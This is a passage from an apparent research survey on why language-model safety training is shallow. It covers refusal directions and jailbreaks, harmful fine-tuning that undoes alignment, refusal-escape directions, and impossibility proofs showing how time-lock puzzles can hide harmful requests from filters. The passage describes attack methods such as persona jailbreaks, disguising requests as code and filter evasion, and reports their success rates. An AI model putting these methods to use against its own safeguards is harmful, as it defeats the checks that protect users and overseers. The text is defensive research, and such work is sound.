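The argument can perhaps be repaired, because the later part of a refusal would teach the model little if the model's predictions already matched the training refusals, even without being certain of any token. Suppose the base model gives "help" and "assist" a probability of 0.5 each after "I can't", and the example refusals use each word half the time. Half the examples push the score of "help" up by 0.5 and the other half push it down by 0.5, so the pushes cancel. The repaired argument would be a different theorem, and testing it would require measuring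 how closely the predictions match the refusals.

Young (2026) proves a similar result in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, showing that the gradient concentrates on the positions where an answer's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after them. If all remaining continuations are equally harmful, a penalty for harm doesn't favor any of them. This explanation requires the answer's harmfulness to be settled, but its wording can still vary, so probabilities near 0.5 don't contradict it.

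### Position or predictability

Bach and colleagues published a rival account in November 2025. They also hold that gradients concentrate on early tokens, but they attribute this to position. Early tokens get a stronger training signal because they depend on shorter chains of computation, while long contexts dilute the signal for later tokens. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from more terms of the loss than those behind late tokens.

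The two theories make different predictions about a surprising token late in an answer. Bach and colleagues' theory predicts that the token still gives a weak training signal because it comes late, while Lyu and colleagues' theory predicts a strong signal because the model gave the token a low probability.

Qi and colleagues ran something close to this test when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. The original model gives a refusal at that point a very low probability. Training on only 256 harmful instructions made the model far better at returning to a refusal, which favours the explanation based on predictability. The evidence isn't decisive, since a weak signal can add up over repeated training. Still, transformers use the same weights at every position, and base models learn to predict tokens deep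 inside long documents, so position alone can't be much of an obstacle.

Bach and colleagues' own measurements fit both theories. They counted tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the safety-trained model, and found more of them in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, even late in the answer. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. When they penalised these tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, the success rate of attempts to make it abandon its refusal fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general tests changed by at most one or two points. This is good evidence that the remaining base-model preferences matter, but it doesn't show why training didn't remove them.

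The training data may be part of the cause. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one is often in the early tokens. If so, a model would learn mostly how to begin an answer, even if its training method treated all positions equally.

### Elasticity and the ease of undoing safety training

Safety training is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The losses and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, so the model changed most there.

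Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation, which they call *elasticity*. It relies on the equivalence between prediction and compression. A compression program that uses a model's predictions needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token the model gives probability $p$, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

Let $D_1$ be a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, $D_2$ a small one used for alignment, and $D_3$ a much smaller one added later. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$. As the relative size of the addition, $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$, grows, both get worse at rates related by

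$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data deteriorates roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer one stretches further.

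The proof treats the three datasets as one collection that the model compresses together, but developers use them one after another, and their order may matter as much as their sizes. Ji and colleagues also assume that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, and they name this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

Their first experiment tested whether models resist alignment. They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later version's answers. This held in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the losses might be lower because an earlier version's answers are easier to predict.

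The second experiment is more convincing. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. A pull towards the pretraining data explains the faster deterioration, but it's less clear why the models trained on more good examples also ended up worse than the others.

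Elasticity doesn't predict where in an answer the damage will occur, but the location matters. Qi and colleagues repeated their harmful fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. After training, 4.6% of replies were harmful, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. The penalty also worked during harmless fine-tuning, though it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.7% to 37.4%.

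If the size of the dataset matters most, developers should build safety into the pretraining data, which is the larger dataset. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, resisted later fine-tuning unusually well, which fits this idea. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text, but still calls deep alignment an open challenge.

### Spreading refusal along the answer

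After training on the examples in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 2.8% of the time when it was 5 tokens into a harmful answer, down from 42.1%, and 4.5% at 40 tokens, down from 57.0%. Adversarial strings added to the request still worked 18.4% of the time on the 330 instructions, about half as often as before. The model's win rate against an older model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Harmful fine-tuning could still undo its safety training.

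Lyu and colleagues predicted a gap in this protection. If models continue whatever they have started, an attacker could also push one off its refusal in the middle, after it has already refused for many tokens. They compared three kinds of further training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, after 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text:

| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Mid-refusal, 25 | Mid-refusal, 100 |
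|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery at the start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery anywhere in a refusal | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training a model to recover from harmful text at the start of an answer helped less when the harmful text was in the middle, so depth is not the whole problem. Training it to recover anywhere removed most of this gap and cut the success rate of adversarial strings from 34.5% to 2.5%. However, longer stretches of harmful text at the start still succeeded about a fifth of the time, and on Gemma-2-9b-it this training did worse at the start than the simpler method. In the comparison above, Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. This test is crude because it also counts harmless or meaningless continuations as successes.

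Training can change later tokens without such artificial examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented preference data in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. Even standard DPO had some effect at these positions, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the theorem but unsurprising if the model's predictions are far from certain.

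### Moving the decision in front of the answer

If the first words of an answer determine the rest, developers can choose what the model writes first. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. The simplest version rewards the model for deciding to refuse at the end of a conversation labelled harmful and to comply at the end of one labelled harmless, so training needs no separate judge.

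The method targets attacks spread over several turns, in which no single message looks harmful. The table gives results for two models before and after training, in per cent:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five tests | 59.9 | 90.4 | 46.1 | 93.4 |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0 | 58.5 | 22.3 | 75.2 |
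| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 10.0 | 20.4 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| Harmless requests refused (XSB) | 30.0 | 54.4 | 15.6 | 56.8 |
| General ability, average of six tests | 66.3 | 66.8 | 65.0 | 64.6 |

General ability hardly changed, but over-refusal roughly doubled or worse on nearly every measure, and on XSB the trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests. These tests use requests that look suspicious, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Attacks written by people still succeeded about 40% of the time on Llama and 25% on Qwen3. Ma and colleagues replayed fixed attack scripts and acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attackers.

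Prompting for an assessment and a decision, without training, raised the average safety score only to 66.3% on Llama and 71.8% on Qwen3. The trained model differed from the untrained one throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and less as the reply went on. Removing the decision line from training reduced safety more than any other change Ma and colleagues tried. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly increased over-refusal. This is somewhat unexpected given *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026), which traces jailbreaks to refusals that lack deep reasoning and so might suggest that the assessment is the important part.

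Ma and colleagues overwrote the models' decisions to test whether the decision controls the reply. Forcing a decision to refuse made even the untrained models safe. But the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones when both were forced to comply, so training had changed the replies as well as the decisions.

The protection was still limited in depth. When Ma and colleagues forced a refusal and then pushed the models into a harmful reply, the untrained models lost most of their safety within a few tokens. The trained Llama model lost its safety gradually, while the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than the untrained one. To do this, an attacker would need to write part of the model's reply, and the method assumes that users can't.

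A model that continues a harmful answer may still have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The model's internal state at these markers distinguished harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers got longer. Its state at the last token of the answer gave a much weaker signal.

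## What inside the network lets a harmful request escape refusal?

A model can keep writing an answer even when its internal state clearly shows that the answer is harmful. The mechanism that detects harm must therefore be at least partly separate from the one that produces a refusal. Since 2024, researchers have looked for both mechanisms inside the network and measured how closely they are connected.

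### Hidden states and directions

A transformer passes each token's embedding through a stack of layers. The list of numbers at any point along the way is the token's *hidden state*. A layer adds to this list instead of replacing it:

$$\tilde x_i = x_i+\mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i),\qquad x_i^{\text{next}}=\tilde x_i+\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde x_i)$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (MLP) processes each token separately. The running total is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the total at the final token determines the probabilities for the next token.

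A concept such as refusal can be a direction $v$ in this space, like the features in superposition, and the reading $v\cdot x$ is high when the concept is present. Since a reading could merely correlate with the concept, researchers check that moving the state $x$ along $v$ changes what the model does.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a direction in models' hidden states that controls whether they refuse. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions, and suppressing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. The finding held in 13 open-weight chat models, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Jailbreaks seem to act on the same direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that the hidden state lines up with it much less when a model reads an adversarial prompt.

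### Recognising harm without refusing

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave an early reason to doubt that the refusal direction is simply the model's measure of harm. They trained small classifiers to tell malicious questions from normal ones, using only the hidden state at the last token. After the first few layers, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time, and they did about as well on base models as on safety-trained ones. The ability to tell malicious questions from normal ones therefore comes from pretraining.

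Safety training changed the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues converted the states in those layers into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. In safety-trained models, malicious questions led to words with a negative tone and normal questions to words with a positive one. Base models did not show this pattern. Across seven chat models, jailbreaks worked less often in models whose middle-layer words were more consistent (correlation −0.81).

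The classifier behind the 95% figure could have relied partly on style, because the malicious questions came from attack benchmarks while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that accuracy was near chance before the first layer, but this doesn't rule out reliance on style. In the official chat format, the last token is the same for every question, so at that stage it can't carry any information about the question.

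*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's request with the state at the last formatting token after it. When the model accepted a harmful request, the state at the first position resembled those of other harmful requests, while the state at the second resembled those of other accepted requests. Information about harmfulness thus appeared at the first position and information about refusal at the second.

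Zhao and colleagues then changed the states directly. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Moving the state along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Moving it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same change made the model refuse ordinary requests. They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm signal hardly changed. This fits Zhou and colleagues' result, because undoing safety training would not remove something the model learned in pretraining.

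Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the angle between the two directions layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B they were closest around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. The team then looked at successful jailbreaks of three kinds, at layer 27:

| Attack | Harm reading of the prompt | Refusal reading of the prompt | Both readings during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
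| Assigning the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting the request | Low | High | High |
| Disguising the request as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The persona attack is the clearest case in which the model detects harm but does not refuse. The rewriting attack is hard for any simple account to explain, because the model complied despite a high refusal reading. A high reading on this one direction is evidently not enough to produce a refusal.

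Chua and colleagues conclude from the last column that a model recognises harmful content while generating it. This is true in the limited sense that the model's internal state has to reflect the text so far for the model to continue it. Harmful replies would be expected to score high, because Chua and colleagues derived the harm direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones.

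Their defence trains a model so that both readings rise together on harmful text. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The code attack's success rate fell much less, from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that the training strengthens an existing harm signal, so it helps little when that signal is missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary preference training cut the code attack's success rate to 15.7% on Llama, though the model then refused almost half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Chua and colleagues didn't test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

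### One refusal direction or several?

Later work has found that a single direction is too simple. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

of some basic directions $b_i$ at right angles to one another, except zero. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. They therefore searched for directions that stayed unaffected when they intervened on the others, and found several. This suggests that more than one mechanism produces refusals.

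*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model cannot do. The directions for these kinds of refusal were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6). Yet moving the model's state along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests in parallel. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

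Suppressing the safety-refusal direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues explain both results by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, and that each kind also has features of its own. The original finding still holds in that one direction is enough to push a model towards refusing, but it is less accurate as a description of what refusal consists of.

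### Refusal-Escape Directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) describes the gap between harm and refusal mathematically. Let $X$ be the embeddings of a harmful prompt, $H(X)$ the final hidden state, and $Y$ a direction in that state that points from refusing towards answering. The Jacobian $J$ of $H$ gives the effect of any tiny change in $X$ on the final state. The component of $H(X)$ along $Y$ increases fastest when $X$ changes in the direction $J^*Y$, where $J^*$ is the transpose of $J$.

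Part of that change might also make the request seem less harmful to the model. Chen and colleagues assume that, close to $X$, only changes within some subspace $\mathcal U(X)$ affect how the model interprets the harm. Removing the part of $J^*Y$ inside this subspace leaves a *Refusal-Escape Direction*:

$$R_Y(X)=P_{\mathcal U(X)^\perp}\big(J^*Y\big)$$

The projection $P_{\mathcal U(X)^\perp}$ keeps only the component orthogonal to $\mathcal U(X)$. If $R_Y(X)$ is zero, any tiny change that shifts the model towards answering must also change its harm reading. If $R_Y(X)$ isn't zero, refusal depends on something besides harm, which an attacker can exploit.

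In a two-dimensional example, suppose an input has coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its harm reading is $x_1$, its refusal reading is $0.8x_1-0.6x_2$, and the model refuses whenever the refusal reading is positive. The harm direction $(1,0)$ and the refusal direction $(0.8,-0.6)$ are about 37 degrees apart. A harmful request at $(2,0)$ has a harm reading of 2 and a refusal reading of 1.6, so the model refuses.

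The answering direction, $(-0.8,0.6)$, is the opposite of the refusal direction. Removing its harm component leaves $(0,0.6)$, which points along $x_2$. Moving the input three units in that direction, to $(2,3)$, keeps the harm reading at 2 but lowers the refusal reading to $1.6-1.8=-0.2$, so the model answers.

For an angle $\theta$ between the two directions, the distance to the point where refusal stops is $2\cot\theta$, which is about 2.7 at 37 degrees and 11.3 at 10 degrees. A smaller angle therefore makes the attack harder, but the attack would be impossible only if the directions were parallel, because then no movement along $x_2$ would stop refusal.

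### Tracing the direction back through the network

A real network has many layers, and the mismatch can arise in any of them. Chen and colleagues carry the harm subspace forward through the network, one block at a time, and carry the answering direction backward. Before block $t$, they split the backward direction into a part $A_t$ inside the harm subspace and a part $R_t$ outside it. With $J_t$ as the Jacobian of the block, the chain rule gives

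$$R_t=B_t+J_t^*R_{t+1},\qquad B_t=P_{\mathcal U_t^\perp}\big(J_t^*A_{t+1}\big)$$

$B_t$ is the *leakage* at that block. It comes from a direction that lies inside the harm subspace after the block but partly outside it when traced back to the block's input.

A block that stretches one coordinate is enough to cause leakage. Suppose input changes along $(1,1)$ affect the harm reading and changes along $(-1,1)$ do not. The block doubles the second coordinate, so the harm direction comes out as $(1,2)$. Let the refusal direction after the block also be $(1,2)$. The change $(-1,1)$ comes out as $(-1,2)$, and its refusal reading is $-1\times1+2\times2=3$. This change therefore shifts refusal without changing the harm reading, even though the harm and refusal directions match at the output.

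Repeating the step from the last block to the first gives a sum, which Chen and colleagues group by component:

$$R_Y(X)=S_{\text{norm}}+S_{\text{attn}}+S_{\text{mlp}}+S_{\text{res}}+S_T$$

The first term comes from normalisation, which rescales each token's state to a standard size and so changes angles. The next two come from attention and the feed-forward layers. $S_{\text{res}}$ comes from the residual wiring, which adds a layer's contribution to the old state. $S_T$, the final mismatch, is the part of the answering direction at the output that lies outside the output's harm subspace. It is a route to answering that bypasses the model's interpretation of harm.

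The decomposition is exact because it follows from the chain rule and bookkeeping. It would be just as exact if $Y$ and $\mathcal U$ had nothing to do with refusal and harm, so its exactness is not evidence that the theory is right.

### What the experiments can show

Chen and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model and each of five attacks, they collected 100 harmful prompts that the model refused, each paired with a jailbreak version that it answered. They aligned the two versions of each prompt, filled the gaps with all-zero placeholders and interpolated linearly between their embeddings.

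They report that the escape direction was zero at the original prompt and grew much larger once they added placeholders. The final mismatch was the most stable and prominent contribution. Along the path, the escape direction accounted for nearly all the shift towards answering. Many Qwen3 cases counted as jailbroken within the first 5% of the path, while the Llama and Gemma models typically took between 20% and 60%.

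Some of this follows from the set-up. Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of harm, so they defined the harm subspace as the input direction to which refusal was most sensitive at the original prompt. As they acknowledge, this definition makes the escape direction zero at that prompt. It also puts the placeholders outside the harm subspace, so any influence they have on refusal counts as escape.

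The share of nearly 100% has a similar problem. Three of the five attacks keep the original request and add text around it. For these attacks, only the placeholders change along the path, so the share must be 100% or very close to it, whatever the network does. The other two attacks rewrite the request, so a share near 100% is less automatic for them.

The comparison of components is more informative, because the definitions don't require the final mismatch to be the largest. But every pair came from a successful jailbreak. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing these pairs with failed attempts and harmless edits, and testing whether shrinking the escape direction makes jailbreaks fail. No one has done this yet, so the theory describes attacks that succeeded but has not been used to predict any.

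### Do the assumptions hold?

The theory treats the input as continuous, but real prompts are made of tokens. This doesn't affect the total shift in the answering signal, which depends only on the two ends of the path, and both ends correspond to real text. The points in between generally don't, and a different path could divide the shift differently among the components. The early successes on Qwen3 are therefore hard to interpret. The judge also counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which could include confused replies.

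A local subspace for harm is a stronger assumption. Suppose the harm reading is $x_1+x_2^2$. At $x_2=0$, a tiny change in $x_2$ has no effect to first order, so $x_2$ counts as safe to change. But increasing $x_2$ from 0 to 3 raises the reading by 9. A jailbreak that adds hundreds of tokens is also a large move. The theory allows for large moves by letting the subspace vary from point to point, but the experiments kept it fixed along each path. Chen and colleagues accept that harmful meaning may depend on more than first-order effects.

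Chua and colleagues derived harm and refusal separately, so their measurements provide an outside check on the theory. Their persona attack fit the theory, with a high harm reading and a low refusal reading. The rewriting and code attacks lowered the harm reading, which an escape direction by definition does not do. At best, the theory explains some jailbreaks, and others work because the model fails to recognise the harm.

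The last assumption is that the relevant functions are *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. If such a function is zero on a small patch, it is zero throughout the connected region. The decomposition only requires the functions to be differentiable, but Chen and colleagues use the stronger property to show that normalisation, residual wiring and the final mismatch each contribute either nowhere in the region or almost everywhere in it. They also use it to derive a conflict between removing escape directions and keeping the model useful, one of several such trade-offs.

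Networks with smooth components satisfy this assumption reasonably well. But "almost everywhere" puts no lower limit on the size of a contribution. A leak of one part in a billion would count but might be far too small to exploit.

### Attention and expert routing

Kumar and Mishra see a gap in the theory of both attention and mixture-of-experts architectures. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so anything an attacker adds around a request can influence the first word of the reply only through attention. Chua and colleagues cite work which found that successful adversarial strings suppress the refusal direction by capturing the model's attention.

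In Chen and colleagues' decomposition, however, attention was not the most consistent contributor. The two findings are compatible because the decomposition assigns each contribution to the place where harm and refusal diverge. Attention may link that contribution to the attacker's tokens without being credited. A designer therefore can't use the decomposition to tell whether a different form of attention would be safer.

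In mixture-of-experts models, the router's choice of sub-networks, or experts, may also matter. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared how often three models chose each expert for harmful and harmless prompts. In OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts per token, the differences pointed to some experts as possible safety specialists. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 larger experts, the differences were spread more evenly. An entropy measure of this spread, based on the top-ranked expert, was 3.17 for Mixtral and 1.66 for OLMoE. The paper suggests that a few large experts have to be generalists, but a comparison of three models can't establish this when they differ in many other ways.

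When experts specialise, safety training can easily leave unsafe behaviour in place. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make a model look safer by changing the routing while leaving the experts responsible for unsafe answers unchanged. A prompt that changed the routing again might then bring back the old behaviour. Dense models don't have this version of the mismatch between harm and refusal.

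The theory of escape directions doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models. When the router switches experts, the network's output can jump, so the theory's smoothness assumption holds only among inputs routed to the same experts. Harmful and harmless requests may be routed to different experts, and then the argument can't connect them. All five models in the experiments were dense, so the theory wasn't tested on mixture-of-experts models either.

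### Safety that depends on few neurons

Refusal can also be concentrated in a small part of the network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, cite several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of a model's neurons greatly weakened its safety training but had little effect on its general abilities. They tried to spread the safety behaviour out by gradually switching off the neurons that mattered most for safety during further preference training, so that other parts of the network had to learn to refuse. They switched the neurons back on at the end.

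The table gives results before and after this training. The first two columns are scores from 0 to 1 for how harmful the answers were when an attacker interfered with the network itself. The third is the average success rate of ten kinds of reworded harmful request:

| Model | Interference with key neurons | Interference with the refusal direction | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
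| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

The results in the second column are the most interesting, because the training didn't target the refusal direction. They suggest that the single direction is partly a product of how developers usually train models rather than a fixed property of transformers. The protection also held up fairly well when the attacker could remove three times as many neurons, with scores between 0.25 and 0.39. Over-refusal stayed at 4% or less on 100 prompts from a 250-prompt test, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko had trained the models on the other 150.

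Comparisons on Gemma-2-2B separate the effect of switching off neurons from that of extra safety training. The same training alone lowered the first score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons gave 0.50. Switching off the safety neurons lowered it to 0.23, so the choice of neurons mattered for that attack. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko don't report the same comparison for reworded requests, so extra safety training might explain much of the improvement there.

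They also didn't directly measure how widely safety was spread after training, or whether harm and refusal had become more closely connected. These properties are different because a refusal mechanism could involve every neuron and still respond to something other than harm, as in the two-dimensional example. Measuring the angle between the harm and refusal directions before and after this training would show whether spreading refusal out also aligns the two more closely.

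## Do the impossibility theorems rule out a complete defence?

A complete defence would prevent every harmful output, whatever a user or attacker typed. Nobody has built one, and since 2025 several papers have offered mathematical proofs that it is impossible. Each proof covers only certain defences and does not apply to many that developers use.

### Filters that do less work than the model

Developers often put a filter in front of a model to block harmful prompts. When someone finds a new jailbreak, updating the filter takes much less work than retraining the model. The filter also has to use little computation, because it checks every prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter can block the harmful prompts and let innocent ones through if it uses far less computation than the model.

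The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, however many processors the solver has. In the best-known version, the puzzle is a pair of numbers $n$ and $r$, and its solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

This is the remainder when $r$, squared $t$ times, is divided by $n$. The maker chooses $n$ as the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do all $t$ squarings one after another. The maker knows the primes and can replace the exponent $2^t$ with a much smaller one, its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

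For example, let $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The solver squares ten times modulo $n=77$ and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by $(p-1)(q-1)=60$, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4=16$ at once. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover them from $n$.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes text with a language model normally uses random numbers to choose among the likely tokens. Ball and colleagues replace these numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted request that only the puzzle's solution unlocks. Both look random without the solution, so the resulting text looks like an innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle and carries out the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

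The formal theorem is that for any model $M$ that takes about $t$ steps per token, and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is another model $M'$ that behaves like $M$ on nearly all innocent prompts but obeys the hidden requests. For some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, no filter that takes far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps can reliably tell innocent prompts from those with hidden requests.

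Because of the exponent, the theorem applies only to filters that take far fewer steps than the model. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and $t$ were a trillion, it would cover only filters with far fewer than a million steps, ignoring constants. It would not cover a filter that took a tenth as many steps as the model. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than models such as GPT-5. But the theorem concerns the number of steps that have to happen in sequence, not the number of parameters. A filter that classifies text in one pass takes few such steps, while a model that reasons over thousands of tokens takes many, so the gap in sequential steps may be wider than the gap in size.

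Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it doesn't cover filters that are as powerful as the model or only somewhat weaker. Their argument against equally powerful filters is practical. If such a filter were trustworthy, it could replace the model, and if it weren't, it would need a filter of its own.

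The 2025 paper also gives versions of its result in which the attacker defeats every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient program. In these versions, the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key. Another result covers filters that edit prompts instead of blocking them. If a watermark (a hidden signal in text) survives a certain class of edits, the same technique can carry a hidden request past a filter limited to those edits.

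### A model built for the proof

Ball and colleagues built $M'$ to search its prompts for hidden puzzles, which ordinary models don't do, and they accept that its behaviour may look contrived. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model can be jailbroken. The title of Quanta Magazine's article, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore too strong.

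One reply is that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model whose weights it cannot inspect. Its filter would have to work on every possible model, so a single model on which it fails is enough to rule it out. This argument is good when the model itself may be malicious, but much weaker for a developer who adds a filter to a model it trained honestly.

Ball and colleagues also reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. There is already some evidence that the same is happening with filters. Quanta Magazine describes a later attack, inspired by the theorem, on chatbots including Google's Gemini. It disguised requests in a way that the models could undo but their filters could not. The disguise was simple, and Jaiden Fairoze,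 the lead author of the work, said it involved no actual cryptography. A somewhat stronger filter could presumably undo it too, so the attack shows that a gap in computing power between filter and model can be exploited, but not that the gap is unavoidable.

Existing filters also fail in more ordinary ways. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreaks through two open filters without disguising them further, and 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma.

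### Harm that only shows later

An output filter has more information than an input filter, since it sees both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter is easy to build when the harm in an answer is easy to recognise. Their theorem concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

They represent this harm by a function that scores every output. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this function. For every model $M$, they construct a model $M'$ and a scoring function under which the outputs of $M'$ are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the outputs of $M$. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model.

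The proof therefore constructs the definition of harm as well as the model. Under the new definition, an output is harmful if it contains a puzzle that unlocks something harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem with this change of definition made explicit. The theorem does not cover answers that a person could misuse immediately, because a filter can read those as well as the person can. It is more relevant to code or long plans whose effects nobody can predict without executing them.

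### Three properties that cannot go together

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, represent such a defence by a function $D$ that turns each prompt $x$ into another prompt $D(x)$. A score $f(x)$ measures how badly the model behaves in response to $x$. The prompt is safe if $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$ and unsafe if it is above. They prove that $D$ cannot have all of these properties:

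- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that $f(D(x))<\tau$ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that $f$ is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, or all in one piece. (It also needs a mild technical condition, that any two different points can be separated.)

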